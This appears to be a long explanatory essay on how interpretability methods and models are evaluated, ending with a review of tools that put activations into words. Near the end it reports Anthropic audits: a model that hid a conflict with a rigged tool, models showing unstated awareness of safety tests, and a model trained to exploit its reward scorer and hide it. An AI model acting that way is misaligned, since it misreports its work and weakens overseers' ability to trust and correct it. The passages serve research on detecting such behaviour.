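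Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, the bank's procedure ranks the possible notices exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. The procedure therefore implies a particular view of what makes a notice faithful, and they ask whether the law and the purpose of the notices support that view.

They favour a reference close to the approval threshold, as in the official example, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and because it should help people see where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrate the procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

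Interactions are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default (higher means riskier), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

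Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank the notices differently here. Replacing late payments and inquiries, the factors named in the bank's notice, with the reference's values lowers the log-odds by 5.5. Replacing credit history and late payments lowers them by 7, so a notice naming that pair scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the named factors and replacing the rest lowers the log-odds by 4 for the bank's notice and by 6.5 for the alternative, so the bank's notice scores better on sufficiency.

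Shanklin and colleagues caution against having lenders rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because a lender might apply a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one would change nothing, just as deleting "superb" changed nothing, and neither would appear in the notice. They leave the question of interactions open.

### Can an algorithm be trustworthy in general?

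Li and colleagues require a trustworthy algorithm to be faithful to any deep model, but only in the information that the algorithm gives. This limit seems to leave room for Shanklin and colleagues' argument. However, Li and colleagues assume that the algorithm alone determines what that information is, and the bank's notice shows that it also depends on how the output is used. The output is true if it is read as naming the two factors with the largest shares of the difference in score under the Shapley rule, but false if it is read as naming the two whose correction would help the applicant most.

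Some general verdicts are still possible. If a tool's output never depends on the model, no informative reading of it can be true of every model, so the tool fails for every purpose. A tool can also be approved in general for a specific claim. For example, the gradient gives the correct slope for any differentiable model, and a proof establishes this better than any benchmark. Algorithms that estimate or approximate, such as LIME, need tests on many models and inputs, and the results hold only for the claim tested. Sun similarly concludes that no single measure is enough for every task.

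So "trustworthy" needs a qualification, such as "accurate about the effect of deleting single words, for this family of models". The qualified claim is weaker than Li and colleagues hoped for, but a lender could act on it. The lender would still have to show that it is the claim the applicant needs.

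## Comparing the interpretability of different models

To compare models, Li and colleagues keep one trustworthy interpretation algorithm $A$, the inputs $x_i$ and the settings $s$ fixed and change only the model $f$. A model's score is the average match between its interpretations and something people recognise:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{match}\big(A(f, x_i, s),\, r_i\big)$$

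Here $r_i$ is the reference for input $x_i$, such as a human outline of the object. The survey lists Network Dissection, Consensus and the Pointing Game as methods of this kind. It also includes tests that compare the errors of networks and people on unusual images. These tests need no interpretation algorithm, but people may still be unable to understand a network that makes human-like mistakes.

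### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, score a layer of an image network by counting the concepts that its units match. A unit is one of the layer's grids of activations, with a value for each position in the image. The reference is Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and software has labelled the colours. The method has four steps:

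1. Run the network on the Broden images and record the activations of each unit $k$.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. Compare this with the region $L_c(x)$ labelled with concept $c$, by dividing their overlap by the area they cover together:

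$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

The threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 200 pixels belong to both. The ratio is 200/2,300, or about 0.09, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks are not part of a lamp. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

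Network Dissection also checked its labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained to recognise places. For the units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden contains few of the simple patterns that early layers respond to. A unit gets no credit for responding to a concept missing from Broden, even if the concept is clear to a person.

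ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising many things in it. The number of detectors also depends on the number of units. When Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 units to 768, the network had many more detectors than the standard AlexNet and about the same accuracy.

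### What rotating a layer changes

Their most interesting experiment changes the score without changing any of the network's answers. Imagine a layer with two units, where $a_1$ responds to lamps and $a_2$ to dogs. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The unit $r_1$ now responds to both lamps and dogs. No information has disappeared, since $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt2$ is exactly $a_1$.

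Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so each new unit mixed all the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. If $g$ is the rest of the network and $r$ is the rotated layer's output, replacing $g$ with $g'(r) = g(Q^{\top}r)$ undoes the rotation and gives the same output for every image. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is separate from the power to tell images apart, and that researchers have to measure it separately.

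The rotation may have made the model less interpretable, or it may have changed only what the algorithm finds. The function $f$ is the same, but interpretability, if it is a property at all, is a property of how a model computes $f$, and the rotation changed the intermediate numbers. By that standard, the rotated network resembles the five-leaf tree padded out to 5,000 leaves, but only weakly. Nobody can read 5,000 leaves, whereas anyone who knows $Q$ can recover the original units with one multiplication, which the rotated network itself does next. An algorithm that searches for directions instead of reading single units, such as a sparse autoencoder, could in principle find the lamp direction in both versions.

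Most of the fall therefore seems to come from what Network Dissection measures, which is how well concepts line up with single units. This is a real but narrow property of a network. The experiment also shows that training gave AlexNet's own axes a special role, because random directions matched far fewer concepts than those axes did.

Adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors, although accuracy was similar with it (50.5%) and without it (50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique makes it easier for a network to rotate the axes of its representations as it learns. If so, the two networks may represent much the same concepts, and we may only need a different method to interpret the one with fewer detectors.

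Human tests of single units also cast doubt on the ranking of architectures. *Network Dissection* suggests that deeper architectures are more interpretable, but *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found no interpretability benefit from a larger model, more data, or any of the architectures and training schemes it compared. Like *Network Dissection*, however, the 2023 paper assumes that features line up with single units, so it would miss rotated concepts, which are represented by combinations of units.

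### Consensus

Labelling images is expensive. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, avoid it by using the models themselves as the reference. They run LIME on a committee of $m$ models for the same image. Let $w_{jk}$ be the weight that LIME gives to patch $k$ for model $j$, and let $\|w_j\|$ be the length of that model's list of weights, treated as a vector. The committee's vote for the patch is

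$$v_k = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{w_{1k}^2}{\|w_1\|} + \dots + \frac{w_{mk}^2}{\|w_m\|}\right)$$

A model's score is the cosine similarity between its own weights and the committee's, averaged over all images. The paper repeats the procedure with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, and uses a different formula for the vote and the similarity.

The committees had 81 models for ImageNet and 85 for a collection of bird photographs. More accurate models tended to agree more with the committee. The correlations between this agreement score and accuracy were 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad on ImageNet, and 0.91 and 0.88 on the bird photographs. The pattern did not hold among the 16 ResNets on the ImageNet committee. ResNet18, for example, had a LIME score of 0.816 and an accuracy of 71.5%, while a version of ResNet152 had a lower score, 0.793, but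 a higher accuracy, 80.1%.

For five networks, Li and colleagues compared the scores with Network Dissection and with ratings from people:

| Model | Rank in Network Dissection | User rating | Consensus score, LIME | Consensus score, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 2 | 1.715 | 0.849 | 0.038 |
| ResNet152 | 1 | 1.625 | 0.846 | 0.037 |
| VGG16 | 3 | 1.585 | 0.821 | 0.030 |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 1.170 | 0.734 | 0.026 |
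| AlexNet | 5 | 0.840 | 0.594 | 0.021 |

The orders are almost identical, which is unlikely to be chance. But the older networks at the bottom are also less accurate than those at the top, so any measure that rises with accuracy would produce roughly this order. The user ratings aren't independent evidence, because people were judging the output of the same algorithms that produced the Consensus scores. They saw LIME or SmoothGrad heat maps from two unnamed models and chose the one they thought better revealed the model's reasoning, but they had no way to check whether the heat maps reflected that reasoning correctly.

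A model's agreement with other models measures how typical it is, not how interpretable it is, since a typical model may be easy or hard to understand. Suppose nine horse classifiers rely on a copyright tag and a tenth relies on the horse. If LIME identifies this correctly, the weights for the horse and the tag are $(0, 1)$ for each of the nine and $(1, 0)$ for the tenth. The committee's vote is then $(0.1, 0.9)$, so each of the nine scores 0.99 and the tenth scores 0.11.

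In the experiments, the committee's heat maps mostly highlighted the right thing, and they matched the outlines of the birds better than those of any single model. But Li and colleagues warn that this may fail when a photograph contains several objects, and they call the link between their scores and interpretability "coincidental". Their survey still lists Consensus as a way to evaluate model interpretability.

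### People as the reference

More accurate networks can agree less with people about which parts of an image matter. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compares gradient heat maps from 84 networks with heat maps from ClickMe, a game in which players mark the parts of an image that they think matter for recognising the object. It uses gradients because they have no settings to tune for each network. It measures agreement as the rank correlation between the network's map and the players' map, divided by 0.66, the correlation between one half of the players and the other.

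DenseNet121 agreed most with people, reaching 38% of the agreement among people themselves. Agreement fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt classified 85.8% of images correctly but reached only 22%, no better than BagNet33, which classified 63% correctly. A single average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture, did at least as well as half of the networks.

Heat maps alone can't show whether the newer networks rely on different parts of the image or just have noisier gradients. Fel and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment in which 199 people had to tell animals from other objects with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. They found the same trade-off between a network's accuracy and its similarity to people, so the difference in strategy is probably real. But that doesn't necessarily make the newer networks harder to understand,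 as the copyright-tag rule for horses showed.

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to match the human maps, which made the networks more accurate and more similar to people. Because this training directly rewarded a match between gradients and human maps, that match is weaker evidence about the trained network's strategy.

### One score for two purposes

The Pointing Game is simpler than Network Dissection or Consensus. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) name an object in the picture, such as a chair, and take the highest point of the heat map for that object. The point is a hit if it is on a chair or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits for each kind of object, averaged over all the kinds.

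They designed the game to compare algorithms, including their own, and deliberately left the accuracy of the classifier out of the score. The survey by Li and colleagues lists it as a measure of models. The same results can serve either purpose, as these percentages for the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs show:

| Source of the point | CNN-S | VGG16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
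| Gradient | 78.6 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| Deconvolution | 73.1 | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 78.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |

Each column of the table compares algorithms on one network, and each row compares networks under one algorithm. But either the algorithm or the network can cause a miss. For one network, the heat map for "sink" highlighted the tap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network, which had learned from pictures where sinks and taps appear together. A faithful heat map should then highlight the tap, even though this counts as a miss in the game. Comparing algorithms therefore requires assuming that the networks use the named object, while comparing networks requires assuming that the algorithm shows what they use, and the results in the table can't justify both assumptions.

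The ranking of the networks also changes with the interpretation algorithm. CNN-S scores higher than VGG16 under the gradient and lower under deconvolution. On COCO, a harder collection of photographs, GoogLeNet comes last of the three under deconvolution, with 35.7%, and first under contrastive excitation backprop, with 53.8%. Its first place may be partly due to the settings, since Zhang and colleagues took the heat maps for their own method from a different layer in each network.

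The Consensus scores contain similar reversals. On ImageNet, DPN68 scores higher than EfficientNetB0 with LIME (0.849 against 0.727) but lower with SmoothGrad (0.0297 against 0.0355), even though the two algorithms' scores have a correlation of 0.825 across all 81 models.

An invented example shows what it would take to settle such a case. Two algorithms produce heat maps for two models, and the numbers are the average overlap with human outlines:

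| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Model 1 scores higher under A, but model 2 scores higher under B. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because both models average 0.55. We also can't prefer A just because it produced the highest score, since a tool that ignores the model and outlines the largest object might score even higher.

The comparison lacks evidence about whether the algorithms are accurate. Researchers could plant a known feature in versions of both models, or delete what each heat map highlights and check whether the outputs change as predicted. If A passes on both models and B fails, they can conclude that model 1 overlaps more with the outlines. A has to be tested on both models because an algorithm can be accurate about one architecture and not another. If both algorithms pass on both models, they are probably measuring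 different things, such as the effect of deleting a patch and the effect of slightly brightening it. The person choosing a model then has to decide which of those matters.

### Asking people to predict the model

Simulation tests measure understanding more directly. People try to predict a model's output, and their predictions are compared with its actual output, so the score doesn't depend on a heat map being accurate.

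Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear model. In the first three, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The two-feature formula, in dollars, was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

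With one exception, the researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same rounded price, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented. In the first two experiments, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula did this best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than even people who saw no formula. These participants could not use the eight-feature linear model to predict the answers, although such a model seems interpretable in theory.

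People who were better at predicting a model's output did not make better decisions with it. They followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although on ordinary flats they would have done better by accepting the model's price. The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature formula prices at an implausible $1,516,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't.

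The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimate before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula distracted people from how unusual the flat was. Two senses of interpretability, being able to predict the model and being able to catch its errors, therefore need separate tests. Only varying the number of features changed the model itself, since showing or hiding the formula changed people's access to it.

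Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, varied the algorithm instead. They tested 32 undergraduates on networks that judged film reviews or predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input with the network's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The network was right and wrong equally often, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

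Besides LIME, the methods included Anchor, which gives rules that nearly guarantee the prediction, and Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits that reverses it. Prototype gives a similar training example, and Composite combines all four. The numbers are changes in the students' accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
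| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns group the responses by subject, and the last two group the same responses by test. Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 estimates in the table, about one would reach that level by chance if no method worked, so even these two are modest evidence. Both also have wide margins of error, at around nine percentage points.

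Students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, but these ratings predicted accuracy poorly. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is compatible with no relation.

When a method helps people predict a model, Hase and Bansal say it improves the model's interpretability. In the terms used here, LIME changed what the students knew but not the income network. Prototype is an exception because it is a separate network with slightly lower accuracy, so its results reflect changes in both the algorithm and the model. The students' average accuracy before they saw any explanations was 63% for reviews and 71% for income, which is closer to a measure of the networks themselves. Running that part of the test on two models for the same task would compare their predictability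 without any interpretation algorithm.

### Comparisons from 2026

Human tests are slow. *XAI-Arena* (2026) instead uses language models to rate explanations on eight dimensions, for predictive models that included a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. The choice of predictive model accounted for about 28% of the variation in transparency ratings and 6% in faithfulness ratings. Logistic regression scored highest on both. The choice of model accounted for less than 2% of the variation on the other dimensions, including interpretability.

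These ratings need checking against people's performance. Language models were trained on many statements that logistic regression is transparent, so a language-model rater that can identify the model it is assessing may partly repeat them. The small effect on interpretability is also hard to interpret because the raters scored explanations, and very different models can produce similar explanations.

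A healthcare benchmark, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), mixes the concepts in its interpretability score, which is a weighted sum of the transparency of a model's structure, the consistency of its explanations for similar patients, and the accuracy of explanations from tools such as SHAP and LIME. Suppose the three parts have equal weights and a model gets 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, for a total of 0.5. Replacing LIME with a more accurate tool could raise the last part to 0.9 and the total to 0.6, although the model hasn't changed. Reporting the three parts separately would avoid this problem.

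*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is more cautious and compares interpretability only between models of the same kind. It counts non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees. These counts don't show whether a tree with 20 nodes is easier to follow than a linear model with 10 coefficients, but they require no interpretation algorithm and anyone can reproduce them.

Researchers often measure the interpretability of features inside language models with automated scores, for which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much these scores depend on the procedure by varying the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices produced more variation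 than switching between three sparse autoencoders, on all four metrics and both language models they tested. For one metric on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder for less than 7%.

Averages were steadier than the scores of individual features. On Pythia-160M, the mean of another metric stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, while on three of the four metrics the ten best features from one random draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best from another. Van der Ben and colleagues were comparing autoencoders, which are part of the tool, but the same noise would affect a comparison of two language models. A small gap between the models' average scores would mean little until someone repeated the measurement with new passages and a different describing model.

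## Language models that describe the activations of other models

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed features, which a language model then has to describe. Several newer tools skip the features and feed a model's activations directly to a second language model, which answers in words. These answers are much easier to read than a heat map, but they can come from the second model's own knowledge instead of the activations. It was trained on a lot of text about horses, for example, so it can give a sensible answer about them without using any information from the model it is supposed to describe. LIME contains no information about horses, so whatever its heat map shows comes from the model, the photograph or the settings.

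### Feeding activations to a second model

Here, the target is the model under examination and the describer is the second model. Patchscopes replaces one of the describer's activations with the target's activation vector for one token while the describer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The describer then completes the sentence. The describer needs no training if it is a copy of the target. Otherwise, researchers fit a simple map from the target's activations to the describer's.

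Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the target's activations for every token at one layer into the describer's first layer, together with a question. The describer must be trained for this on activations paired with questions and known answers.

In both cases the interpretation is

$$e = g(q, h)$$

where $g$ is the describer, $q$ is the prompt or question, and $h$ is what the target computed from its input $x$. The answer may draw on facts that the target added to $h$, on the words of $x$ that $h$ still contains, or on facts that $g$ learned in its own training. Only the facts the target added are worth the trouble, since anyone can read $x$ and put the question to $g$ directly.

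### A baseline without activations

Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, did exactly that. They took six kinds of question from earlier work on these tools, such as the currency of a country, the maker of a product and the constellation of a star. Patchscopes and LIT received the target's activations. The baseline was the same language model with only the input text and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens, and these are the average scores:

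| Method | What the describer receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations for all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation for one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had one attempt at each question for every layer of the describer and needed only one to be right. On Llama 3, LIT beat the baseline on the two questions about athletes (for example, 0.84 to 0.76 on which sport they play) but lost to it on which country a dish comes from (0.45 to 0.58).

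The baseline's score shows that a describer could do just as well on these questions by recovering only the input text. The questions therefore can't test whether LIT uses the information the target model added.

Millicent Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for that. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the target's activations at layer 15, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3 along with the question. With activations for all tokens, this method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With a single activation, the better of two reconstruction models averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with all its attempts, but only about 0.10 when limited to one attempt at layer 15.

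The activations therefore contain most of the information a describer needs to answer from the text. The experiment doesn't show whether LIT actually works this way. LIT still outperformed the reconstructed text on both questions about athletes, contrary to the paper's claim that reconstruction always did better under matched conditions.

### When the two models know different things

To separate the target's knowledge from the describer's, Millicent Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the person's name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy on the country fell to 3%. LIT's answers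 now matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so LIT seems to have been guessing from the names.

In the third version both the names and the attributes were fantasy, so stereotypes were no help. The researchers varied which of the two models had learned the facts. Averaged over the six attributes, the scores were:

| Target trained on the facts | Describer trained on the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
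|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The most damaging result is in the bottom row, where the target had no information about these people. An accurate description of its activations could not have included their favourite foods, but the describers supplied them anyway and scored as well as when the target had that information.

The zeros in the top row are harder to interpret. A model may be able to answer a question even when the answer isn't present in the activations that researchers extract, which here came from layers 1 to 15, roughly the first half of the network. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only about 0.25, in a version where each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so perhaps the activations contained little information about the answers. That doesn't explain the bottom row, where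 the describers produced facts that the target had never learned.

These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger describers might behave differently.

### True sentences about the wrong thing

Suppose one language model has learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and another has been taught that it is Sydney. Both read a sentence about Australia's capital. A describer recovers only the word "Australia" from their activations, fills in the rest from its own training and reports "Canberra" both times. Canberra is the capital, but the report is wrong about what the second model learned, and it is right about the first only because the describer happens to have learned the same fact.

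Checking the sentence against an encyclopaedia would only make the mistake harder to notice. A randomisation test would probably miss it too, because random parameters would also garble the word "Australia", which would change the describer's answer. The test has to change only the piece of knowledge being tested. Millicent Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the target and the describer give different answers, then checking whether the describer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations.

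A describer's reliability therefore depends on its relation to the target. It may be right about a copy of itself but wrong about a model with different training. This is a problem for Xuhong Li and colleagues' hope that researchers could establish once that an algorithm is trustworthy and then use it on any model. In the Canberra example, the describer fails on the model whose beliefs an investigator would most want to discover.

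### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains LIT-type describers on a broader set of tasks, with about a million examples. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training includes open questions about activations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after the tokens the activations came from. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of its target, and researchers also apply it to variants of the target that were trained further. These variants can provide a fairer test than the questions about currencies, because they may have learned things the oracle hasn't.

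Activation oracles are still difficult to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that a model could match a perfect oracle's score by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites a test of published oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept may be present in the activations even if the oracle cannot put it into words.

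The wording of the question can also influence the answer. Researchers at Anthropic trained their own oracles on a single, narrow dataset and found that simple rewordings moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted "out of ethical concern", which gives the oracle a plausible answer.

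### Natural language autoencoders

The same researchers prefer a tool that takes no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair a describer with a second module, the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under examination. The describer turns one activation vector $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector $\hat{h}$:

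$$h \to z \to \hat{h}$$

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training rewards texts from which the reconstructor can recover $h$. It takes place in two stages:

1. Another Claude model reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The describer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.
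2. The describer writes texts for new activations and gets a higher reward when $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ is smaller. Meanwhile the reconstructor learns to make better use of the texts.

The measure of success is the share of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage reached about 0.3 to 0.4 and the second 0.6 to 0.8.

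### What reconstruction shows

An FVE of 0.7 shows that the text contains a lot of information about the activation, because a describer that ignored $h$ could not reach that score. But the score doesn't show that the sentences are true, or even that they mean anything.

If a target had only four possible activations, the describer could write "tea", "sun", "dog" and "Tuesday" for them. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover every activation perfectly, for an FVE of 1, but a person reading "Tuesday" would learn nothing about the activation. Something similar happened in early experiments without the first stage of training, where some runs degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose.

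Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their finished autoencoders for such codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also considered whether the describer might just copy the input. It sometimes quotes sentences from the input, but its texts are under 500 tokens and many inputs are longer, so it cannot copy those in full.

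A description can be false even when its words have their ordinary meaning. Given the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the describer generated the false claim that the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". Given a passage about Korean historical records, its description included a specific source that the passage never mentions. Anthropic's researchers found that such false claims about the input were common, and that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details.

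The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. A false detail may help the reconstructor. For example, if a passage is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names the wrong king still indicates roughly the right kind of activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

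People can check claims about the input by reading it, but not claims about what the model was computing, which are the ones that make the tool interesting. Scores on five tests with known answers improved during training, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one of them for Claude Opus 4.6). The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five, so they use these tests only to compare autoencoders with one another. Millicent Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the earlier benchmarks.

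### Editing the description

Changing the description and observing the effect on the target model gives better evidence. For the carrot couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at the end of the first line only. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

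Adding a vector related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely in any context, so a second experiment used an edit that didn't name the outcome. The task required an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector.

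Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the target as the words suggest. They are less direct evidence about the describer, because the researchers could have written the "rabbit" and "mouse" texts by hand, and the steering might have worked even if the describer had never mentioned a rabbit.

### Auditing Claude

Anthropic used these autoencoders while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning that language long before the model used it, as if the model had identified the user as a native speaker. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and the researchers then found such examples. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, as the heat maps did with the copyright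 tag on the horse pictures.

In another case, the model had to use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model gave 491 as the answer without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before the tool ran. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this by finding features for "ends with 91" already active at that point.

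Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for signs that a model treats a safety test as a test, even when its output doesn't mention this. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions indicated a test. They found such signs in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model's output never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a response, these percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not estimate how strongly the model "believes" it is being tested.

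The describer's own knowledge matters here too. Test questions have a recognisable style, so a describer that recovered part of the text could identify a benchmark even if the target had not. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the number of flagged responses stayed the same or fell in each. This fits their account, but it could also happen if the describer were reacting to the text. In another experiment, they left the prompts unchanged and added a vector for "this is a test" to the target's activations. The number of flagged responses rose, and it fell when they subtracted the vector. So the describer can detect the concept in activations, though this doesn't show that the concept was there before they added it. The researchers warn that a describer might make inferences beyond what an activation contains, but they think this is less likely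 when it receives one activation instead of the whole text.

They also set up an auditing game in which an AI agent had to find the underlying motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They had trained this model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

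The describer in this game started as a copy of the altered model, so it had been through the same training and could have supplied the motive from its own parameters rather than from the activations. This makes little difference to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy has the same knowledge. But it weakens the evidence that the model was using that knowledge when it behaved oddly in the game, for example by adding chocolate to a recipe.

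### How far developers rely on these tools

Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes that recur over several tokens and look for independent evidence before trusting a finding. The method also takes a lot of computation, because an autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. In May 2026, Anthropic considered it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

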